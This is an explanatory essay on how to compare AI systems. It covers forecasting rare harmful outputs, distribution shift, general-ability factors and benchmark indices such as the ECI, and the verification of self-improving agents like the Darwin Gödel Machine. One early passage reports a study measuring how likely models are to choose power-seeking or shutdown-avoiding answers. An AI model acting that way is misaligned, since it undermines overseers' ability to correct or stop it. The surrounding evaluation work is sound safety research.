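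Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, to about 2.7 at one in 10,000 and 1.8 at one in 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore about 10⁻¹·⁸, or between 1% and 2%.

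Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the riskiest query across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

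They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions and measured how likely it was to choose answers that involved, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the method a tester who saw no failures in 900 queries could only say that fewer than about one query in 300 would fail. The forecasts are still extrapolations, and with only ten data points, chance could have a large effect. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas deployed models receive billions a day.

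The method also needs near-failures to extrapolate from. If B were flawless, B′ would have an elicitation probability of exactly 0 for every question except x, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

### When the inputs change

A random sample measures performance on the distribution it came from. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send queries from the same distribution as the test, but acknowledge that users may find new applications and attackers may adapt to the model. Sampling also relies on a system behaving the same way under test as in use.

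We can measure a change in the inputs by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of inputs under the two distributions. For example, if 10% of new inputs are of a kind that never came up before, the distance is at least 0.10.

If B's lead is *m*, B stays ahead after any change with a distance less than *m*/2. A change with distance *d* moves a total probability of *d* from some inputs to others. At worst, it moves this probability from inputs where D is 1 to inputs where D is −1, which lowers B's lead by 2*d*. The new lead is therefore at least *m* − 2*d*, which is positive if *d* is less than *m*/2.

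No better guarantee is possible in general. In the 64-bit example, only B is right on 15% of questions and only A is right on 5%, so B leads by ten points. Moving five percentage points of probability from the questions only B gets right to those only A gets right makes both 10% and removes the lead. If B leads by ten points in a random sample of 2,952 questions, we can be 95% confident that its true lead is at least five points, and therefore that it would stay ahead after any change in the probabilities with distance below 0.025.

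A small distance between two input distributions is hard to confirm from samples alone. Two random samples of 1,000 questions each would almost never share a question, even if both were drawn uniformly from all 64-bit questions. The tester needs some other reason to believe that future inputs will resemble past ones.

Majumdar emphasises how easily a change in the distribution of tasks can make an agent fail. According to the small-mass shift lemma, if an agent fails on even one task, then for any η between 0 and 1 there is a new distribution within distance η of the old one on which the agent fails with probability at least η. To construct it, we multiply all the old probabilities by 1 − η and then add η to the probability of the task the agent fails on. If that task is very rare under the old distribution, testing on the old distribution gives no warning of the failure.

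The lemma is correct, but Majumdar draws too strong a conclusion from it. Suppose the breadth condition in Majumdar's definition of AGI allows an agent to fail on up to 5% of tasks. Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a qualifying agent fall short, but the proof uses changes larger than 5%. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks, changing the distribution by a distance of 0.04 or less cannot push it over the limit. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit.

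A large change in the distribution of tasks can change whether an agent qualifies as AGI, according to Majumdar's relativity theorem. For example, an agent's breadth depends on the distribution, because the agent always succeeds if all the probability is on a task it does well on and never succeeds if it is all on a task it fails. Majumdar also shows that when there are finitely many tasks, an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions is its score on its worst task.

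B's average is at least as high as A's under every distribution only if B does at least as well as A on every input. If A does better on even one input, a distribution that puts all its weight on that input gives A a higher average.

### Can a finite record settle the question for every distribution?

In Theorem 6.6, which concerns samples of an agent's behaviour and not its code like the undecidability theorem, Majumdar makes a broader claim. An evaluator sees an agent attempt *n* random tasks and must answer yes or no to whether the agent qualifies as AGI under the distribution the tasks came from. The evaluator does not know that distribution. Majumdar states that for every rule the evaluator might use, there are two distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, such that the agent qualifies under μ₀ but not under μ₁, and

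$$P_{\mu_0}(\text{yes}) + P_{\mu_1}(\text{no}) \le 1.$$

If this were true, every rule would be wrong at least half the time under one of the two distributions.

The proof starts with a distribution μ₀ on which the agent always succeeds. As in the shift lemma, μ₁ gives a probability of ε to a task the agent fails and shares out the rest as before, with ε large enough to break the breadth condition. The bad task is missing from a sample of *n* tasks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the evaluator then can't tell μ₁ from μ₀. So the probability of "yes" under μ₁ is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ times the probability of "yes" under μ₀. But this gives only

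$$P_{\mu_0}(\text{yes}) + P_{\mu_1}(\text{no}) \le 1 + \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big]\,P_{\mu_0}(\text{yes}),$$

and the right-hand side can be almost 2. With ε = 0.06 and 100 tasks, the bad task is missing from the sample only about 0.2% of the time. An evaluator who answers "yes" only after seeing no failures would then be right every time under μ₀ and about 99.8% of the time under μ₁.

The printed inequality fails whichever distributions we choose, at least for breadth alone. Suppose the agent fails with probability *f*₀ under μ₀, which is within the limit, and with probability *f*₁ under μ₁, which is over the limit. For the rule "yes if there are no failures", the sum is 1 + (1 − *f*₀)ⁿ − (1 − *f*₁)ⁿ, which is always greater than 1 because *f*₁ > *f*₀.

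A slightly weaker claim is true. Let the agent fail on exactly 5% of tasks under μ₀, which is just allowed, and on 5% plus a tiny amount γ under μ₁. We can choose the two distributions so that they differ only in moving a probability of γ from a task the agent does well on to one it fails. A sample of *n* tasks then reveals the difference with a probability of at most *n*γ, so for any rule

$$P_{\mu_0}(\text{yes}) + P_{\mu_1}(\text{no}) \le 1 + n\gamma.$$

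If γ is one in a million and the evaluator sees 1,000 tasks, the sum is at most 1.001, so any rule is right at most 50.05% of the time under at least one of the distributions. We can bring this bound as close to 50% as we like by making γ smaller. Therefore, no finite sample can reliably settle every case, but the difficult cases are those in which the agent is almost exactly at the limit.

Nobody is likely to care whether an agent fails on 5% of tasks or on 5.0001%. Suppose the evaluator only has to be right when the failure rate is either at most 5% or at least 5% + γ, and either answer is acceptable in between. If each attempt shows clearly whether the agent succeeded, the evaluator can count the failures and answer "yes" when their share is below 5% + γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong answer is at most e^(−*n*γ²/2). To keep this below α, it is enough to test

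$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^2}$$

tasks. For a 5% risk of error, this is about 2,400 tasks if γ is five percentage points and about 60,000 if it is one. The same number works for every distribution of tasks, so the evaluator does not need to know which one the sample came from.

Similarly, no fixed number of random inputs can always show whether A or B has the higher average, because the two averages may be almost equal. But about 2,400 inputs are enough to distinguish a lead of at least ten points from no lead, with a 5% risk of error.

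## Does success on tested tasks predict success on untested ones?

A random sample supports conclusions only about the input distribution it came from. To predict how A and B will compare on other kinds of task, a tester needs some reason to expect the results to carry over. One such reason would be underlying ability, the fourth reading of "more intelligent". If one general ability affects performance on many tasks, scores on those tasks should be correlated, and a few of them should help predict the rest. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for over a century, and researchers now look for it in language models.

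### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how well they could tell musical notes apart. All the correlations were positive, so a child who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Spearman proposed that each result depends partly on a common factor, g, and partly on something specific to that test.

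A test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If the tests' specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so real data can easily contradict the theory.

Suppose that every task has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor. The correlation between any two tasks is then 0.81, and the score on one accounts for 0.81², or about 66%, of the variation in scores on another. The average score on ten tasks accounts for 79% of the variation on an eleventh. Even with a general factor this strong, no number of tasks can account for more than 81%, because the remaining 19% is specific to the new task.

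People who do well at one task tend to do well at others, but this need not be true of algorithms. Among chess programs, translation programs and route planners, success at one task would probably predict failure at the others, since each program does well at one task and fails at the rest.

### A general factor in language models

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounted for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete results. The paper's correlations also need checking, because it gives their range as 0.42 to 0.96 but reports 0.04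 for one pair.

The largest sample is from Ilić and Gignac (2024), who studied 591 models. According to the summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found a factor with an average loading of 0.81 that accounted for about 66% of the variance, and they called it "Artificial General Ability". They also needed another factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

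Burnell and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors in the results of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so these factors were far from independent. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but reports patterns that this factor does not explain. Among models of equal general ability, those that scored better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to score worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid popular falsehoods.

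Researchers disagree about what the factor means. The benchmarks may be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* presents its result as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If people took ten vocabulary tests, a single factor, vocabulary, would explain most of the results.

Another possibility is that the factor mostly separates large, recent models from small, old ones. In the study of 29 models, comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Something similar would happen if a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, because older children do better at almost everything. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the tests would then be only

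$$\frac{0.85 - 0.9^2}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.21.$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a factor found across a wide range of models may help little in choosing between two of the best.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) rejects any comparison with human g. It attributes the factor in language models to correlations in their training data, their architecture, their sensitivity to prompts and how they split text into tokens. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists these influences and does not rule out others. Even if the explanation is right, the factor could still be useful for prediction, because training data that improves many skills at once would be a good reason to expect models that do well on one task to do well on another.

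### An ability parameter for each algorithm

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, turns the idea of a common ability into predictions about individual questions. Each test-taker has an ability parameter θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. The probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The slope determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty.

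Suppose A has an ability of 0, B has an ability of 1, and every slope is 1.

| Difficulty of question | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |

Suppose another algorithm, C, correctly answers 73 out of 100 questions of difficulty 0. Its ability is about 1, so we can predict that it will correctly answer about 12% of questions of difficulty 3 without testing it on any. We can also compare C with an algorithm that took an entirely different test, as long as results from other test-takers have put both sets of questions on the same scale.

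The formula does this through an assumption that testing could not prove. If B's ability is higher than A's and *a* is positive, *a*(θ − *b*) is larger for B at every difficulty, so B has a better chance on every question. This is dominance in chances of success rather than in actual answers. A tester who fits one ability parameter and finds B ahead has not discovered that B is better everywhere, because the model can only put one algorithm ahead on every question or tie them on every question.

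The assumption can still be wrong in ways that a tester could find by asking a few questions of every kind. In the 64-bit example, B leads by ten points, but A alone is right on 5% of questions. If those questions are spread evenly over the 256 kinds, B leads by ten points on every kind, as the model requires. If they fill about 13 kinds, on which A is always right and B always wrong, the model predicts the wrong winner on each of those kinds.

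We could add a second ability parameter, for instance one for chess and one for poker, with separate slopes for each. The model could then describe an algorithm that is better at chess and worse at poker. But each algorithm would have two numbers, and we would need to weight them to decide which algorithm was better overall.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. This works only if the benchmarks have enough models in common, so they left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

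Ho and colleagues then compared two versions of the formula by cross-validation, holding back a tenth of the scores at a time. For the version above, they report an R² of 0.86, meaning that its predictions account for 86% of the variance in the scores. The typical error is about ten percentage points. These figures are probably for the held-out scores. Ho and colleagues do not say so outright, but other figures in the same table imply a smaller error on the scores used for fitting.

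Each held-out score still comes from a benchmark that other models had taken. A harder check uses tasks that were not part of the fit. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to relate the combined capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% for validation. They report an R² of 0.85. The median was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same analysis. The combined score predicted time horizons better than most of its component benchmarks did, although software tasks are fairly similar to those benchmarks.

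The errors also varied by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham (2025), who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variance. One was roughly Ho and colleagues' capability number. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", which means being good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

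The research organisation Epoch AI publishes regularly updated scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model whose ECI score rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

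The current version also includes uncertainty estimates. In one of Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, these scores would correspond to about 36% and 59%. But the intervals assume that the statistical model is correct, and that model allows only positive slopes. Whatever the data, it cannot represent a benchmark on which more capable AI systems tend to do worse.

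A benchmark also gives little information about the ability of models that get nearly everything right. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which a score in the middle of a benchmark's range fixes a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a hypothetical score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points. Two models near the top of every available test may therefore differ greatly in ability without the index showing it.

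### Predicting individual questions

Ho and colleagues predict a model's average score on a benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They point out that an average is little use for this, because if a model scores 79.8% on a mathematics test, we would predict the same 79.8% chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest.

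"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" gives detailed instructions for rating a question's demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it requires. A language model used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

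Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. A single score for overall ability would not show this mismatch.

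For more accurate forecasts, they trained a separate predictor for each model on the demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chances and how often the model succeeds. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

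| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the predictor | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On the familiar tasks, a language model trained directly on the text of the questions predicted success as well as the demand ratings did. On the tasks left out, its AUROC fell to 0.79, slightly below that of the demand ratings. When whole benchmarks were left out, prediction accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited range of their questions. They expect that training data covering more combinations of demands would bring the accuracy back up, but they have not yet tested this.

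These figures are good evidence that results on tested tasks help predict results on untested ones. They are weaker evidence about comparisons between models, because AUROC measures how well the predictor separates hard questions from easy ones for a single model. A predictor could do this perfectly and still be wrong about which of two models is better. Calibration matters more for comparing averages. A calibration error of 0.04 means that a model's predicted average over all the held-out questions is within about four points of the truth, so the predicted lead of one model over another could be off by as much as eight points.

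Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while reasoning models improved on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, questions about other people's beliefs. A large model without step-by-step reasoning can therefore score higher than a small reasoning model on one scale and lower on another. Zhou and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that adding other models to the test doesn't change a model's ability profile, whereas it can change a model's position in factor analysis or item response theory. But the profile does depend on the choice of scales and on the questions available for each.

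### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Two models from September 2026 show how misleading a single score can be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI at launch, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. If that score settled every comparison, Astra would be at least as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on every benchmark.

OpenAI's own launch figures, reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, contradict this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the 7.8-point gap, though differences in tools and settings might explain part of it.

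Astra has not regained its lead in more recent results. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether agents can investigate a client's records and prepare reliable tax work. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, passing 10.8% of attempts, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6%, while Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI designed the test and sells services to AI developers, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks, ranked the models in a different order from Epoch's index, with Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Astra at 61.2. After a revision of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put both at 53. Neither set of scores can show which version measures general capability better, and someone who saw only a table of overall scores would not know that the order depended on the version.

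The single-ability model predicts better when one AI model is a successor of the other. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both versions of that index, though by only 0.3 points on the earlier version. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for Sol. Models from the same developer probably have more similar strengths, so the one that does better on some tasks is more likely to do better on others.

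We can estimate roughly how often the less capable of two models should score higher. Suppose each model's score on a benchmark typically differs from its predicted score by ten points, as in the work of Ho and colleagues, and these errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The gap between two models' scores then typically differs from the predicted gap by about 14 points. If the more capable model has a predicted lead of five points, it will score lower on about 36% of benchmarks. If its predicted lead is 20 points, it will score lower on about 8%.

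The result on Humanity's Last Exam is well within the range the index predicts for two closely matched models. But the index treats departures from its predictions as noise, and many of them may be lasting differences in skill. If Fable 5.1 is better at difficult academic questions, asking more of them will not make its lead disappear. The index is a reasonable guide to which of two very unequal models will do better on a new task. For closely matched models, it is better to test both on the task itself.

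The ability a test measures may belong to a model together with its harness, the software that connects the model to the test, for example by passing it observations and managing its record of earlier turns. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% through the standard interface and 99.9% through another harness, according to MindStudio. Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are in effect two algorithms, and the gap between their scores is larger than most gaps between leading models.

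### Does the number measure intelligence?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale can be perfectly consistent and still have no validity as a test of intelligence. Critics question whether benchmarks, and the numbers researchers derive from them, have construct validity.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers originally designed benchmarks to compare how well methods worked in practical applications, not to measure general cognitive ability, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Zhou and colleagues find that many benchmarks also fail to measure narrower abilities well. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also depends substantially on many other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill, so they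 can hardly distinguish a good reasoner from an excellent one.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies the criticism to the ECI, arguing that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is a distorted reflection of general capability. Benchmark creators also choose tasks with current models in mind, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. The paper adds that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, much as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. This matters for the claim that B is *much* more capable than A, but stretching the scale would not change which of them is ahead.

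Epoch AI accepts some of these limits. It compares the ECI to an IQ test, but warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for such optimisation by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with ones they don't. Estimated capabilities were higher on the advertised benchmarks by less than three months' worth of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

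Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions about twice the influence on the index. The win count had the same weakness when an examiner divided poker into three varieties. With an ability parameter, whoever collected the benchmarks still determines how much each task counts.

A natural reply to the critics is that an ability parameter should be judged by its predictions. If a parameter estimated from some tasks correctly forecasts which algorithm does better on tasks not used in the estimate, it is useful whatever we call it. This test doesn't require us to settle what intelligence really is, and a parameter can fail it. It seems the right standard for someone choosing between A and B, who has no reason to ignore a forecast that is usually correct just because the parameter isn't "true" intelligence.

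But successful prediction supports the parameter only for systems and tasks like those tested. Shoe size predicts reading ability quite well in children, because older children have larger feet and read better, but not in adults. Capability estimates could fail in the same way for a new kind of algorithm. For example, most people find visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI easy and do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both, so a scale built from language models' results can make wrong predictions about people.

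The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how researchers hold out tasks. Holding out random questions tests only whether predictions carry over to similar questions from the same benchmark. Holding out whole benchmarks is a harder test, and it lowered the AUROC of Zhou and colleagues' predictor from 0.84 to 0.75. To support a claim about general intelligence, researchers would need to publish forecasts of which system will win, and by how much, before other people write the tasks. They would also need to count how often they predicted the wrong winner, especially for systems as closely matched as Astra and Fable 5.1.

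## How can a self-improving system tell that a new version is better?

A program that rewrites itself has to compare its current version, A, with each proposed replacement, B. If it accepts B, the next proposal has to beat B. Each change usually makes only a small difference, so the two versions are closely matched, which is the hardest case for any test. A mistake also affects later decisions, because the accepted version designs the next change and may help to judge it.

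Yampolskiy worries that errors will accumulate as a program improves itself. A bug that does no immediate harm is hard to detect, so it can remain from version to version while others are added, until the software fails or evaluates its successors incorrectly. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of adding such a bug, the chance that the program has none after 200 accepted changes is about 13%. He adds that the program would have to test intelligence above its own level, which is an unsolved problem.

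### A test that contains the next test

The most important ability of version N+1 is making a good version N+2. To test this, version N would have to let N+1 build N+2 and then judge the result. But N+2's most important ability is making a good N+3, so the test never ends. This objection came up in an online debate about rebuilding Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules. It was a response to the suggestion that a program could try out its successor on a virtual machine before handing over control.

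The reply was that abilities are correlated enough for an indirect test. Version N can test N+1 by having it write other programs that are hard for N to write but that N can check. If N+1 does this well, it will probably also be good at writing its own successor. This also partly answers Yampolskiy's point about testing a more intelligent system, since some answers are easier to check than to find. But the reply works only if skill at ordinary programming predicts skill at self-improvement.

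### Accepting only proven improvements

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that avoids the regress by relying on proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it would work:

1. The designers give the machine a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. They also give it axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the cost of computation and whatever they know about the environment.
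2. One part of the program works on the machine's ordinary task. Another part, the proof searcher, generates possible new programs together with proofs about them.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep running the old program}).$$

4. When it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the old code, including the proof searcher.

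The right-hand side includes the value of any better program that the old one might find later. The machine therefore switches only if switching now is worth more than continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side includes the effects of every rewrite that follows from this one. A single proof therefore covers N+2, N+3 and all later versions, which removes the regress in principle.

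Some of these proofs might be easy, because the machine only has to show which side is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the short time it takes to install.

Most useful proofs would be much harder to find. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the running time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of that time. If it needs one second to write its proof, the search takes around three trillion years. Schmidhuber suggests reusing parts of earlier successful programs, which would speed up later searches but not the first.

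The machine also needs axioms from which it can prove that a change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with software for editing and running code. A new testing tool designed for one setup can confuse the agent in another, and nobody has axioms that would predict this. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, although he notes that undecidability results such as Rice's theorem matter less for a machine with a limited lifetime. Ten years after his proposal, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had implemented the machine, and proposed judging changes by their observed effects instead.

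### Can a system trust its own proofs?

Suppose N and N+1 both act only on what they can prove in a formal system T. N might reason that N+1 will make only changes that T proves are good, so all its changes will be good. This assumes that whatever T proves is true, and Yampolskiy cites Löb's theorem as an obstacle to proving that assumption.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. So if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove that all its theorems are true.

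N can still accept N+1 if it can prove directly what N+1 will do. This is difficult when N+1 will discover changes that N can't foresee. N could prove that N+1's axioms are reliable by using stronger ones itself, but each generation would then have weaker axioms than the one before.

Yampolskiy also mentions the procrastination paradox. If making a change later is as good as making it now, the machine has no reason to act now, and the same is true at every later moment. Schmidhuber's strict inequality would then never hold. A small penalty for delay solves this problem, as does Schmidhuber's alternative rule, which lets the machine switch once it has proved that switching is at least as good as waiting.

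Schmidhuber plays down the limits of proof, saying that if an improvement has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because engineers often accept unproven changes on the evidence of tests.

### Accepting what scores better

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues relies on such evidence. It starts with one coding agent, built around a fixed language model, and keeps an archive of the agents it produces. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Another model suggests one improvement based on a record of the agent's failures, and the agent edits its own code to implement it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

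Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, every new agent attempts 10 tasks, those that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the most promising attempt 200 in total. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The table shows the best scores after 80 rounds.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
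| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Archiving lower-scoring agents was important because two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score before later changes raised it above all earlier results. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected those two changes.

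One run of the method on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as a run of either simpler system. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. This is another form of the reply to the regress. Their results give the assumption some support, since the system did better when improved agents made the changes than when the original agent made them all. But according to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

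The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, therefore combines an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two offspring solve 24 each, while agent Y solves 24 and its offspring solve 36 and 39. X has the higher score, but X's family solves 43% of its tasks and Y's family solves 55%, so the system is more likely to develop Y further. This directly tests an agent's ability to make successors, and the regress stops after as many generations as the tester has the resources to run.

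In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for suggesting changes stays fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) presents a version that can rewrite this procedure too, which makes it usable for tasks other than coding.

### A thousand worthless changes

A system that relies on test scores will sometimes accept a change because of luck. Suppose it tests 1,000 changes that make no difference, and accepts each one if the result would occur by chance only 5% of the time. It will accept about 50 of them.

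Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 changes are real improvements and that the test detects 80% of them. The system accepts 16 real improvements and about 49 worthless changes, so three quarters of the changes it accepts do nothing. If some proposals are slightly harmful, a few will also get through.

We can prevent this by dividing an error budget among the changes. If each of the 1,000 tests has at most a 0.005% chance of a false acceptance, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 1,000 × 0.005% = 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

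A stricter test needs more evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use Hoeffding's bound to show that the following number of paired tests is enough:

$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance, and β is the chance of missing the improvement. For an improvement of five percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting it, this gives the following numbers.

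| Allowed chance of a false acceptance | Paired tests |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7,200 |
| 0.005% (5% shared among 1,000 changes) | 15,600 |
| 0.000005% (5% shared among a million changes) | 23,100 |

Dividing the budget by 1,000 only slightly more than doubles the number of tests. Small improvements are a bigger problem, because detecting a one-point improvement takes 25 times as many tests as detecting a five-point one.

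These numbers are also conservative. The first two rows fall to about 470 and 1,700 if we use the bell curve and the variance of 0.19 from the 64-bit example. But Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that price, testing each new agent on 1,700 tasks would cost about $10,000, or about $10 million for 1,000 new agents.

If nobody knows how many changes the system will test, we can give the *k*th test a share of 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] of the budget. The shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on sum to one. With a total budget of 5%, the first test can have a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance, but the thousandth only about 0.000005%, as in the last row of the table.

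### Certificates instead of proofs

Wu and colleagues build this into a Statistical Gödel Machine. It accepts a change only if the test result is strong enough for that change's share of the budget. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most the total budget. If the measure of performance stays the same, the program's true average score probably never falls.

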